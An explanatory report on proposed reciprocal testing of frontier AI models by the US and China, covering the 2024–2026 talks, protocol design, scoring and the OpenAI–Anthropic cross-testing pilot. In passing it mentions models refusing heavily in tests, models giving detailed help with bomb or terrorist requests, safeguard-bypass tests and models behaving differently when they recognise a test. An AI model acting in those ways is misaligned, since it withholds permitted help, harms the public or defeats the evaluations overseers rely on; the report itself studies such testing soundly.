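# Reciprocal Testing of Frontier AI Models by the United States and China

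## What reciprocal testing is and where US–China talks stand

Reciprocal testing is a proposed arrangement in which the United States and China would each test their own most capable AI models under a common set of rules and send each other a short summary of the results. No such arrangement is in force. The two governments have discussed the risks of AI on and off since May 2024. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which would be a much smaller step than exchanging test results.

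For example, suppose both governments worry about models that can break into computer networks. They agree on a shared protocol that sets what to test, how to test it, how much effort to put in, and how to score and report the results. Each side builds fifty practice networks to a common specification, plants a flaw in each, and gives the model ten attempts per network. Each country's testers run the test on a new model from their own country. Washington then tells Beijing that the American model got into between 20 and 40 percent of the networks, and Beijing reports a range for the Chinese model. Neither side has access to the other's model or sees the other's practice networks. Each learns something about how dangerous the other's model might be, provided that the two tests measured the same thing and the other side's testers did an honest job.

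Countries can also test across a border in three other ways, which are easy to confuse. In cross-testing, each country tests the other's models, so neither evaluates its own. In joint testing, evaluators from both countries test the same model, often to find out whether their methods agree. A third party could also do the checking, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do when they visit nuclear sites to verify what a government has declared. Reciprocal testing requires more trust than any of these because it gives foreigners no access to the model.

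### The vocabulary of model testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months. The evaluator is the government office, state-backed laboratory or officially authorized private organization that runs the tests.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance, while a safeguard evaluation tests how well its protections stop harmful use. The two can give opposite impressions of the same model. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an example that Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council in September 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into his company that summer. His team asked closed American models for help with the defense, but their safeguards blocked the requests,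 so the team used an open-source Chinese model instead. Those refusals reflected the American models' safeguards and showed very little about their capabilities. To measure capability, testers have to get past the refusals or have the developer switch them off.

Elicitation is testers' work to bring out a model's full ability, such as writing better prompts, providing more tools, allowing repeated attempts and increasing the computing budget. Much of this work goes into the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that can only write text will fail at tasks that it might finish with a command line and a place to keep notes. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard, and a government has some reason to make less effort when it tests its own country's models.

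Test items also leak. If the questions and answers end up on the internet, developers may include them in the next model's training data, on purpose or not, and the score then partly reflects memory. Evaluators keep their best items secret for this reason, and in fields such as biology and hacking they also worry that a good test item is itself a dangerous instruction. Under reciprocal testing, one government would therefore send the other a pass or fail, a score band or a short report, without the items or the full test records. This would leave the recipient with very little to check.

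How much a government can learn about a model without an agreement depends on how the developer releases it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with enough hardware can run and test it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders use it through a paid service with the safeguards on. Before release, they usually cannot use it at all. OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, as Roytburg notes, while Beijing has been courting other countries with open ones. American evaluators can therefore download and test some Chinese models without permission, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with the leading American ones. Foreign evaluators cannot test even an open-weight model until its developer publishes it.

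### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first met on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under the Biden administration. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while a regional specialist, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Both governments published accounts afterwards but had no concrete agreement to report. Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, compared the meeting to "setting up the table". Later that year, the two countries agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter post, credits that agreement to the Geneva talks. The official dialogue then stopped for more than two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing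 and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given how fast the technology had moved.

Trump and Xi Jinping reopened the subject in Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent's reported remarks did not mention common rules for testing. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but he gave no agenda.

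He also thought that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In the meantime, officials met on the sidelines of other meetings. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* records a conversation between the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina. Both countries also signed a set of G20 principles on emerging technologies.

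Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue itself in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides' representatives matched this time, though oddly, since both were economic officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussion as part of trade consultations. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents but left chip export controls out of the system, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept.

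The American position sounded different in public. On 24 September, with Xi in Washington for a summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Yet they agreed to the incident channel by the end of the summit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two official texts together, and they are nearly identical. Each government announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents, but neither text mentions testing. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the State Council used "AI", and it promised the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

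In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Reuters reported the quoted words, which appeared in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing reciprocal testing, but it is still some way off. The prepared remarks described one side's expectation, and "best practices" are testing methods. Bessent did not offer to share American models' scores with China or ask for the scores of Chinese models.

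Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that the main AI result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no statement released after the talks mentions the military understanding. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was vaguer, reporting that Xi had said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control".

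Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He didn't say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The term is broad enough to include pre-release testing, but neither Trump nor Bessent claimed an exchange on testing in the reported remarks from Shenzhen and the days after it.

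It is unclear whether Shenzhen counted as the November round of the dialogue. The caption on legal scholar Gilad Abiri's 24 November opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system, which suggests that he did not regard that subject as settled. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the confirmed date, but no other outlet appears to have reported it, and no public account of a session on that day has surfaced.

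### Methods, results and incident alerts

Governments that want to cooperate on AI risk can exchange methods, results or incident alerts. Public discussion of the US–China talks tends not to distinguish between these, even though each requires a government to disclose something very different.

Incident alerts are the only exchange that both governments have agreed to in writing. One side alerts the other after something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into a system in the other country, so that the accident isn't mistaken for an attack. The September texts leave nearly all the practical details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would handle the alerts on each side. Paul Triolo,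 a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for sharing those reports with each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body with a narrow scope and regular meetings, modeled partly on the two militaries' talks on safety at sea.

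On 10 November, Bessent described an exchange of methods. Evaluators could compare how many attempts they give a model, how they build a harness or how they keep test items from leaking, without revealing anything about a particular model. Some Chinese scholars want such an exchange too. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* cites Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who listed model-evaluation methods among the things the two countries could share, as long as China did not have to submit to frameworks defined by the United States alone. But the exchange is only "expected", based on one government's word. It would also need people who can do it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

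Test results are the sensitive part of reciprocal testing because even a rough score for a named model reveals information about a rival's technology and a particular company's product, before anything has gone wrong. Reciprocal testing requires the two governments to exchange these results. They also need to share their methods, because a score from an unknown test is close to meaningless. As of late November 2026, neither government had announced an agreement to exchange test results or said publicly that it was seeking one.

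The two countries also have no shared multilateral body in which they might already have become used to testing each other's models. China is outside the international network of AI safety institutes, through which the United States and several of its allies work on common approaches to testing. In July 2026, China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries. Roytburg observes that these include no major Western democracies. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

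Trump and Xi's next chance to go beyond alerts is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Tariffs may well push AI off the agenda. Cuts in import duties still await a final decision, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports.

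## How a shared protocol would work, step by step

Reciprocal testing needs a shared protocol, unlike Bessent's exchange of best practices, which would let each government test however it liked. The protocol's drafters will face a fairly predictable series of choices, each of which affects how much either government learns about the other's models.

Drafting rules together is probably safer than running tests together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that rivals could share without advancing dangerous capabilities or exposing secrets, and concluded that shared protocols may be particularly suitable. They were warier of the tests themselves, because evaluating whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves national security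 information that could leak to the other side.

### Choosing the risks and the models

The drafters would start with the risk domains, the kinds of harm the tests cover. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes reviewing models before release for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Cybersecurity is the easiest of these to test, since evaluators can build practice networks and check whether the model breaks in. Biology is harder because the test items can themselves be dangerous. Loss of control partly concerns what a model tends to do when unsupervised, so testers have to interpret its behavior as well as count successes. Agreeing to a domain reveals little about a government except that it takes the danger seriously. A government could refuse a domain in which its own experts know too much, though the refusal might hint at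 that knowledge.

The two sides would next have to decide which domestic models to cover. They could include every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Each government would then have to disclose which models had exceeded the threshold, which would give the other a rough idea of how many advanced chips a company has, a sensitive subject because of export controls. Using a minimum score on a public benchmark (a standard set of test items) would avoid this problem, but a developer could stay out of the scheme by not running the benchmark. Under either rule, the drafters would also have to decide whether to include military models and models that a company uses only internally. Both governments would very likely want to exclude military models, so the most dangerous model in either country might never appear in a report.

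A single model also exists in many versions. If evaluators test it before release, the other government gets a warning in time to prepare, but it also learns that a new model is coming. If they test it after release, their report adds less, because foreigners can often test the model themselves. That may become harder with Chinese models, since MacCarthy writes that China is moving toward keeping its most capable ones closed. Domestic evaluators can get access to a model much earlier than foreigners can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI promised four outside evaluators "deep access" that could include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

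A model can be tested with its safeguards on or off. A government that reports a result with them off reveals roughly what someone who stole the model could do with it. If it reports a result with them on, it shows a rival how easily its companies' safeguards fail. For open-weight models, the result with safeguards off matters more, because anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

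### Building and running the test

If both countries use one public set of practice networks, their scores are directly comparable until the networks appear in training data. Separate secret sets avoid that problem but make the scores harder to compare. Even if a specification fixes the number of machines in each network and the type of flaw, two networks that meet it could differ greatly in difficulty. The same model might get into 30 percent of the American networks and 50 percent of the Chinese ones, and neither government would know about the difference because neither sees the other's set.

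*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that experts from interested countries jointly build benchmarks for military and foreign-policy uses of AI. Jointly built items would be equally hard for everyone, but they would also show each side what the other's experts consider dangerous, and developers in both countries could train on them. The two governments might combine ten common networks with forty secret ones each. If a model did far better on the common networks than on the secret ones, the governments would suspect that its developer had trained on the common ones.

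The protocol then needs a minimum elicitation effort. For the practice networks, it might require two engineers to work on the harness for four weeks before the test, and the model to have a command line, a place for notes and the usual hacking tools. It might also require ten attempts on each network, with a computing budget of $200 per attempt. Five hundred attempts would cost $100,000 in computing, a trivial sum for either government. Both sides would know these minimums but keep their prompts and code secret. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) similarly proposes that the two countries discuss how to organize teams that try to make models misbehave, but not the prompts those teams use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

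Attempts and spending are easy to write into a rule, but skill is much harder, because two mediocre engineers would satisfy the staffing requirement as well as two excellent ones. Since effort and harness can change a score considerably, testers who exceed the minimum should also report by how much.

The scoring rule can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of getting into a network on each attempt. If the score is the average over all attempts, it will be about 5 percent. If a network counts as breached when any of ten attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The rule can also hide differences between models. A model that reached the last step on forty networks but failed each time would score zero, the same as one that never found a flaw, unless the rule gave credit for partial progress.

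### Three ways to report one result

Suppose the American model breached 15 of its 50 networks, or 30 percent, counting a network as breached if any attempt succeeded. The protocol sets the danger threshold at 50 percent.

If the two sides exchange only a pass or fail, Washington reports that the model fell below the threshold. Beijing then knows only that the model got into between 0 and 24 networks. It cannot tell whether the model is nearly useless for hacking or a small improvement away from reaching the threshold. With so few networks, chance also affects the result. A model that would get into 55 percent of such networks in the long run would still fall below the threshold about one time in five. Governments might accept this form most readily because it reveals almost nothing about a company's product.

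With a score band, Washington reports "20 to 40 percent" and adds that, given only fifty networks, the model's long-run rate probably lies between about 19 and 44 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). Beijing can now conclude that the model threatens some networks and is probably still under the threshold. It can also follow the trend, with some caution. A successor that got into 21 networks would move up a band, but a difference of six networks could easily be luck. Because Beijing knows how many networks were tested, it could work out the exact score from an exact interval. Washington would have to round the interval coarsely to prevent that. The interval accounts only for luck, so Beijing still doesn't know whether the testers tried hard or whether the American networks were tougher than its own.

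In a full methods report, Washington would also describe the harness, the prompts, the spending and what happened on each network. If the model had found the flaw in 25 of the 35 failures and then run out of computing budget, Beijing would conclude that 30 percent badly understates the danger. An attacker with more money might get into as many as 40 of the 50 networks. The report would also let Beijing judge whether the American testers were competent, and it would give Beijing a working guide to bringing out a model's hacking ability, which it could use on Chinese models. Fear of that alone may rule out full reports.

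The two sides could instead send the band with a short statement of effort that lists the attempts, spending, staff time, tools and number of failures in which the model ran out of budget. In this example, Beijing would have seen a warning sign in that last number without seeing any prompts.

### New tests and disputes

Singer points out that developers update their models after release and users discover new abilities in them. Test results therefore go out of date, and the protocol has to specify what triggers a new test. Triggers could include a new model, a substantial update, a serious incident, or a new tool such as a web browser. But every report would then reveal that something had changed, and frequent reports would show how fast a company was moving. Reporting on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would hide that pace but could leave a dangerous model in use for months before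 the other side learned of it. The protocol also needs to define "substantial update", or a developer could avoid a new test by splitting one large update into several small ones.

Disputes are almost certain. Beijing might, for example, report a band of 0 to 20 percent for a model that American security companies find excellent at hacking. Washington would need a way to respond without accusing Beijing of lying. The protocol could let it ask written questions, then request another run with a larger budget, and finally suspend its own reports. Beijing would have to disclose more about its harness to answer the questions, and the second run would show how much the score rises with effort. A government could therefore raise disputes just to get this information, so the drafters might limit how many it can raise in a year.

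MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body write the standards and that authorized auditors certify models against them. The body could also rule on disputes, but it would need to see the test records. That would make the arrangement more like third-party inspection and lose the secrecy that reciprocal testing preserves.

### When understating pays

The government that sends the report also controls the test, so it could simply report a lower score than its testers found. Let G be what it gains if nobody finds out and L what it loses if the other side does, both compared with an honest report. If the chance of detection is p, the expected benefit of understating is

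(1 − p)G − pL

which is above zero only while p is less than G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, the dividing line is one fifth, so checks must catch more than one case in five to make understating a bad bet. If L were no larger than G, they would have to catch more than half.

G would include the advantage of surprise, if the government wanted to use the model's abilities against the other side, and the benefit of avoiding pressure to delay or restrict a domestic company's product. The company also has its own reasons to want a low score. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's warning that if a company releases a model after a rival has raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". A high score from an official evaluator could likewise create a record that the company had been warned.

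L would consist mainly of the other government's reaction. That government could stop sending its own reports, distrust the offending country's earlier reports and incident alerts, or restrict that country's models. CSIS notes that repeated dealings make agreements easier to enforce. L includes the future reports that a cheating country would lose, but these are worth little if both sides already expect the arrangement to collapse. L is also smaller if the accuser's only proof comes from spies and it would rather keep quiet than expose them.

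False accusations make cheating harder to deter. Honest tests can disagree, so a government that did nothing wrong may still be accused. If that happens with probability f and brings the same loss L, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises to (G + fL)/(G + L). With G = 1, L = 4 and a 10 percent chance of false accusation, checks would have to catch more than 28 percent of cheating cases.

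The risk of detection does not deter testing that is honest but lax. Suppose an evaluator gives the job to an inexperienced team with a basic harness, gets 10 percent and reports 10 percent. There is no hidden higher score for anyone to find. The evaluator never weighs the chance of detection because it doesn't think it is cheating, yet its government still gets many of the benefits of a low score. If the model later turns out to be far more dangerous, the evaluator can plausibly say that it missed the danger.

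A government could exploit that excuse by staffing the test badly on purpose. If the excuse cut L to a quarter of G, checks would have to catch more than 80 percent of cases, and proving bad intent would be very hard. The minimum effort rules help because they turn some laxity into an identifiable breach, such as making three attempts when the protocol required ten, but they do much less about poor skill.

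### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In cross-testing, the tester has no product of its own to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this on each other's public models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies worked through an API, the interface outside programmers use to build on a model, and each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. They mostly examined what the models were inclined to do, such as help a criminal or flatter a user, and focused less on what the models were able to do.

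Each company found faults in the other's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help to simulated users who asked about bombs or terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time. Neither company seems to have used the exercise to disparage the other. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. The two companies also exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings, which governments could do as an easy way to prevent disputes.

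When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, they had settled very few of the choices that a shared protocol would cover, and each used its own tools with minimal changes. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported. Anthropic also had no access to the models' private reasoning. One Claude model invented scenarios from 250 starting prompts, and another scored the conversations. The scores depended heavily on the choice of prompts, so Bowman and colleagues warn that their absolute values mean nothing. OpenAI replayed some conversations it had devised to trip up particular OpenAI models, so Claude's weak spots may have gone unexamined. In one test of tricks for getting past safeguards, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. Both companies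 said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, and OpenAI called for more standardized testing software.

The exercise also gave no warning before release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so the reports the companies published on 27 August did not cover OpenAI's newest model.

Another proposed agreement would have had the same limit. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had been negotiating again. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of that report, said the agreement would have been legally binding and that lawyers for both companies had joined the talks. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

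The outcome of the deal is unclear. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* says it is not known whether the companies finalized it before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026) described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan wrote two days later that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but he relied on another outlet's summary.

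Ehsan also points out that a tester who can question a model at length can use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. This obstacle would be worse between governments. MacCarthy notes that American officials have already endorsed industry reports that Chinese developers steal AI models. They would therefore be reluctant to give Chinese evaluators that kind of access, especially with the safeguards off.

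## The case for and against exchanging results

Reciprocal testing avoids the distillation problem, since no foreign tester queries the model. But it would require each government to tell a rival how dangerous its own companies' products are, and most writers on the US–China talks don't propose that. They want the two countries to compare testing methods, and not all of their arguments for doing so apply to exchanging results.

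### What American writers would share

Sheehan (2026) makes the fullest American case for engagement in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Under his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its models safer because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other did. Talks would help both get better at this and let each see what the other was doing. Sheehan thinks trust between the two governments is neither realistic nor necessary. He wants each side to gain confidence in the other's understanding of the technology and its risks, rather than in its intentions. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can't just believe them, but a detailed conversation often shows whether the Chinese have worked on it.

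Sheehan proposes that the United States and China share approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or evading human control. He does not propose exchanging scores for particular models. His plan could lead to reciprocal testing, but a score alone would do little to build the confidence he wants, because it doesn't show how well the testers understood the danger.

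In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) adopt Sheehan's idea and insist that the dialogue must not be a negotiation. Neither side would start testing, or restrain its developers, in return for the other doing so. Experts would meet regularly to discuss how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to share its "perceptions, evaluations, and mitigation techniques". "Evaluations" could include results, but they describe all this as best practices, so they probably mean methods.

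MacCarthy and Schonander's rule fits poorly with reciprocal testing, which needs a negotiated protocol and gives each government a reason to stop reporting if the other stops. But their argument leaves room for a less formal exchange. They argue that the United States and China negotiated only the timing and setting of their 2024 announcement affirming human control over nuclear weapons, since each would have kept to the policy anyway. Each government could similarly send the other its test results whether or not the other did the same, though the scores would be hard to compare without common rules.

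Singer would start with testing too. He doesn't propose sharing either a full methods report or a score band, but the report would probably break his limits on sharing prompts and specialist knowledge, while the score band would not. He wants the American government to work closely with AI developers so that its officials don't accidentally give away company or national secrets, and he rejects any deal that trades access to chips for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan also rejects such bargaining because he thinks a government making a half-hearted concession won't do safety work well.

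McGuire is much more skeptical in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He argues that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, which he puts about eight months ahead, and treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. In Geneva, he writes, the Chinese delegation complained about export controls while the Americans outlined shared risks. He argues that any agreement now would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably not keep it.

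McGuire would still hold a narrow dialogue, but he would tighten export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then accept limits on its own AI in return for modest limits on American AI, and it would fear that superior American models would detect any cheating. He says the goal for now should be to create the conditions for a later agreement, although MacCarthy and Schonander cite him as wanting the current talks to produce such limits. He does not discuss exchanging test results, which would restrict neither country's AI, but his doubts about verification also apply to such an exchange.

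Chhabra (2025), who headed the American team in Geneva and now works at Anthropic, told senators that the Chinese Communist Party "does not seek complementarity or coexistence". Outright opposition to exchanging results rests on this premise. If it is right, almost any exchange looks naive. But the one point he asked senators to remember was about advanced chips, and neither he nor McGuire called for refusing talks.

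### What Chinese scholars and state media ask for

Xiao, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods and on what testing to expect before release. She proposes a joint technical working group that meets regularly. Common expectations for testing would be a large part of a shared protocol, but she doesn't ask the countries to exchange results. In May 2026 she also suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. These differ from reciprocal testing because participants rehearse a crisis and don't have to test a model.

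Cai Cuihong objects to frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her objection is about who decides what counts as dangerous, because the government that decides can also choose whose products to restrict. In the same newsletter, she warns against using AI security as a general excuse for limiting open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers. Reciprocal testing could meet her demand for reciprocity if both countries wrote the protocol, since each would keep control of its own tests. A purely bilateral arrangement would still conflict with her view that global AI governance must include developing countries.

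In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Xiao's colleague Dong (2026) asks for more than reciprocal testing offers. Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests before and after a model's release, under rules that the rivals design jointly. Dong concedes that a safety pledge no outsider can check gives Washington little reassurance, but adds that, from Beijing's side, an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models cannot be separated from those companies' interests. Both complaints also apply when a government's evaluator reports on its own country's models.

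Chinese officials have said much less about testing. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to "check brakes before setting off". Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, so the United States has proposed many of the items.

The most specific signal came on 30 August from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV that often hints at official thinking. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the post set two conditions: the United States must first prove that its own companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, and all parties must jointly distinguish real security threats from mere competition. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026)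 also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, and suggests a working group to explore what the phrase means. Taken literally, joint testing would be more intrusive than reciprocal testing.

When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September, China rejected a coordinated slowdown and the state newspaper China Daily called his suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued on the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. If she is right, China might accept a protocol under which both countries report dangerous abilities, but probably not one that automatically requires the developer of a high-scoring model to stop.

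### Whether an unverified report is worth anything

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. A government would like to report a low score whether its model is dangerous or harmless, so the recipient may learn very little from a low score.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new Chinese model is above the danger threshold. A competent, honest test would catch four out of five such models and never raise a false alarm. If Washington fully trusted the Chinese evaluator, a clean report would lower its estimate to about 8 percent. If it thought there was an even chance that the evaluator would send a clean report whatever the truth, its estimate would fall only to about 20 percent.

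A finding that a model is dangerous is easier to believe than a reassuring one, because a government rarely gains by calling its own model dangerous when it isn't, unless it wants to frighten its rival. Washington could therefore take such a finding seriously even from an evaluator it distrusted. But Beijing might not share one. According to the podcast's summary of Schaefer's argument, Beijing would probably withhold information after a major security incident, as it did with COVID-19. If the two governments had agreed to report every six months, a missing report would at least be a warning, though a vague one.

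Sheehan answers the charge of empty talk by arguing that a serious discussion shows whether serious work has been done. This is a good defense of exchanging methods, because experts can ask follow-up questions that someone who hasn't done the work will struggle to answer. It doesn't help much with results, since anyone can write "20 to 40 percent" without running a test, so the people who ran the tests would also have to meet and discuss them. Dong would rely on technical proof, such as tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, but admits that such methods are at an early stage.

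A clean report may do harm if the recipient believes it. In the example, a government that took the report at face value would act as though the risk were 8 percent when 20 percent was the better estimate. Even an honest report can mislead because, as Dong points out, models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Dong opposes one-off certificates for that reason.

Sharing nothing can also mislead. Sheehan argues that without any information about the other side's testing, leaders in both countries will assume that their rival has given up on safety to win the race. A September column in the Jewish World Review similarly argued that each side needs to see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. American policy already rests partly on such assumptions. On 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress, Bessent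 dismissed a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". A hacking score wouldn't have shown whether he was right, though regular reports with a statement of effort might have shown whether China was testing its models carefully before release.

A government using such reports sensibly would act on bad results and keep its defenses in place after good ones. Officials under pressure to save money or approve a product might not do this, so false reassurance remains a danger.

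### What a result gives away

McGuire calls modern AI models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created. If he is right, a rival that sees a model's hacking score learns how powerful a weapon it is. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials already worry that Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding software flaws, could be turned against their country. An official American score would help them judge how serious the threat is, and a low score for the next model would reveal a weakness.

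Beijing also has to worry about how Washington would use a Chinese model's high score. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Xiao writes, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. If a Chinese evaluator told Washington that a model had crossed a danger threshold, it would give American officials an argument for those measures. The two governments could promise not to use the reports in trade disputes, but that promise would be hard to enforce because officials could cite other reasons for their actions.

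Developers already publicize some of this information. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it withheld the model from general release. A score band would add little to that announcement. A government may also want to show its strengths to its rival. McGuire's plan works only if Beijing sees American AI as a profound risk to China's security, and an official score could help persuade it, although McGuire doesn't suggest this.

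This reply is much weaker for unannounced models and for weaknesses, which nobody wants to advertise. The exchange would also be lopsided, because Chinese reports on open-weight models would add little after release, while Beijing would still learn something new from American reports on closed models. Washington therefore has good reason to insist on receiving reports before release. Beijing has reason to want American reports too, since the Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably fears an uncontrollable model from a rushed American laboratory more than one from a Chinese laboratory.

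### Whether testing methods build capability

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that an evaluation of how well a model helps with hacking could also help train a model to hack. The model can practice on the tasks, and the scoring system can reward each success. RAND also compares safety techniques to "seatbelts and brakes", which let a driver go faster. China might put a more reliable model into military systems where it would not have risked using a less reliable one.

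The United States faced a similar choice during the Cold War over permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. It shared the technology with the Soviet Union, but American policymakers were reluctant to share it with Pakistan, in part because they feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

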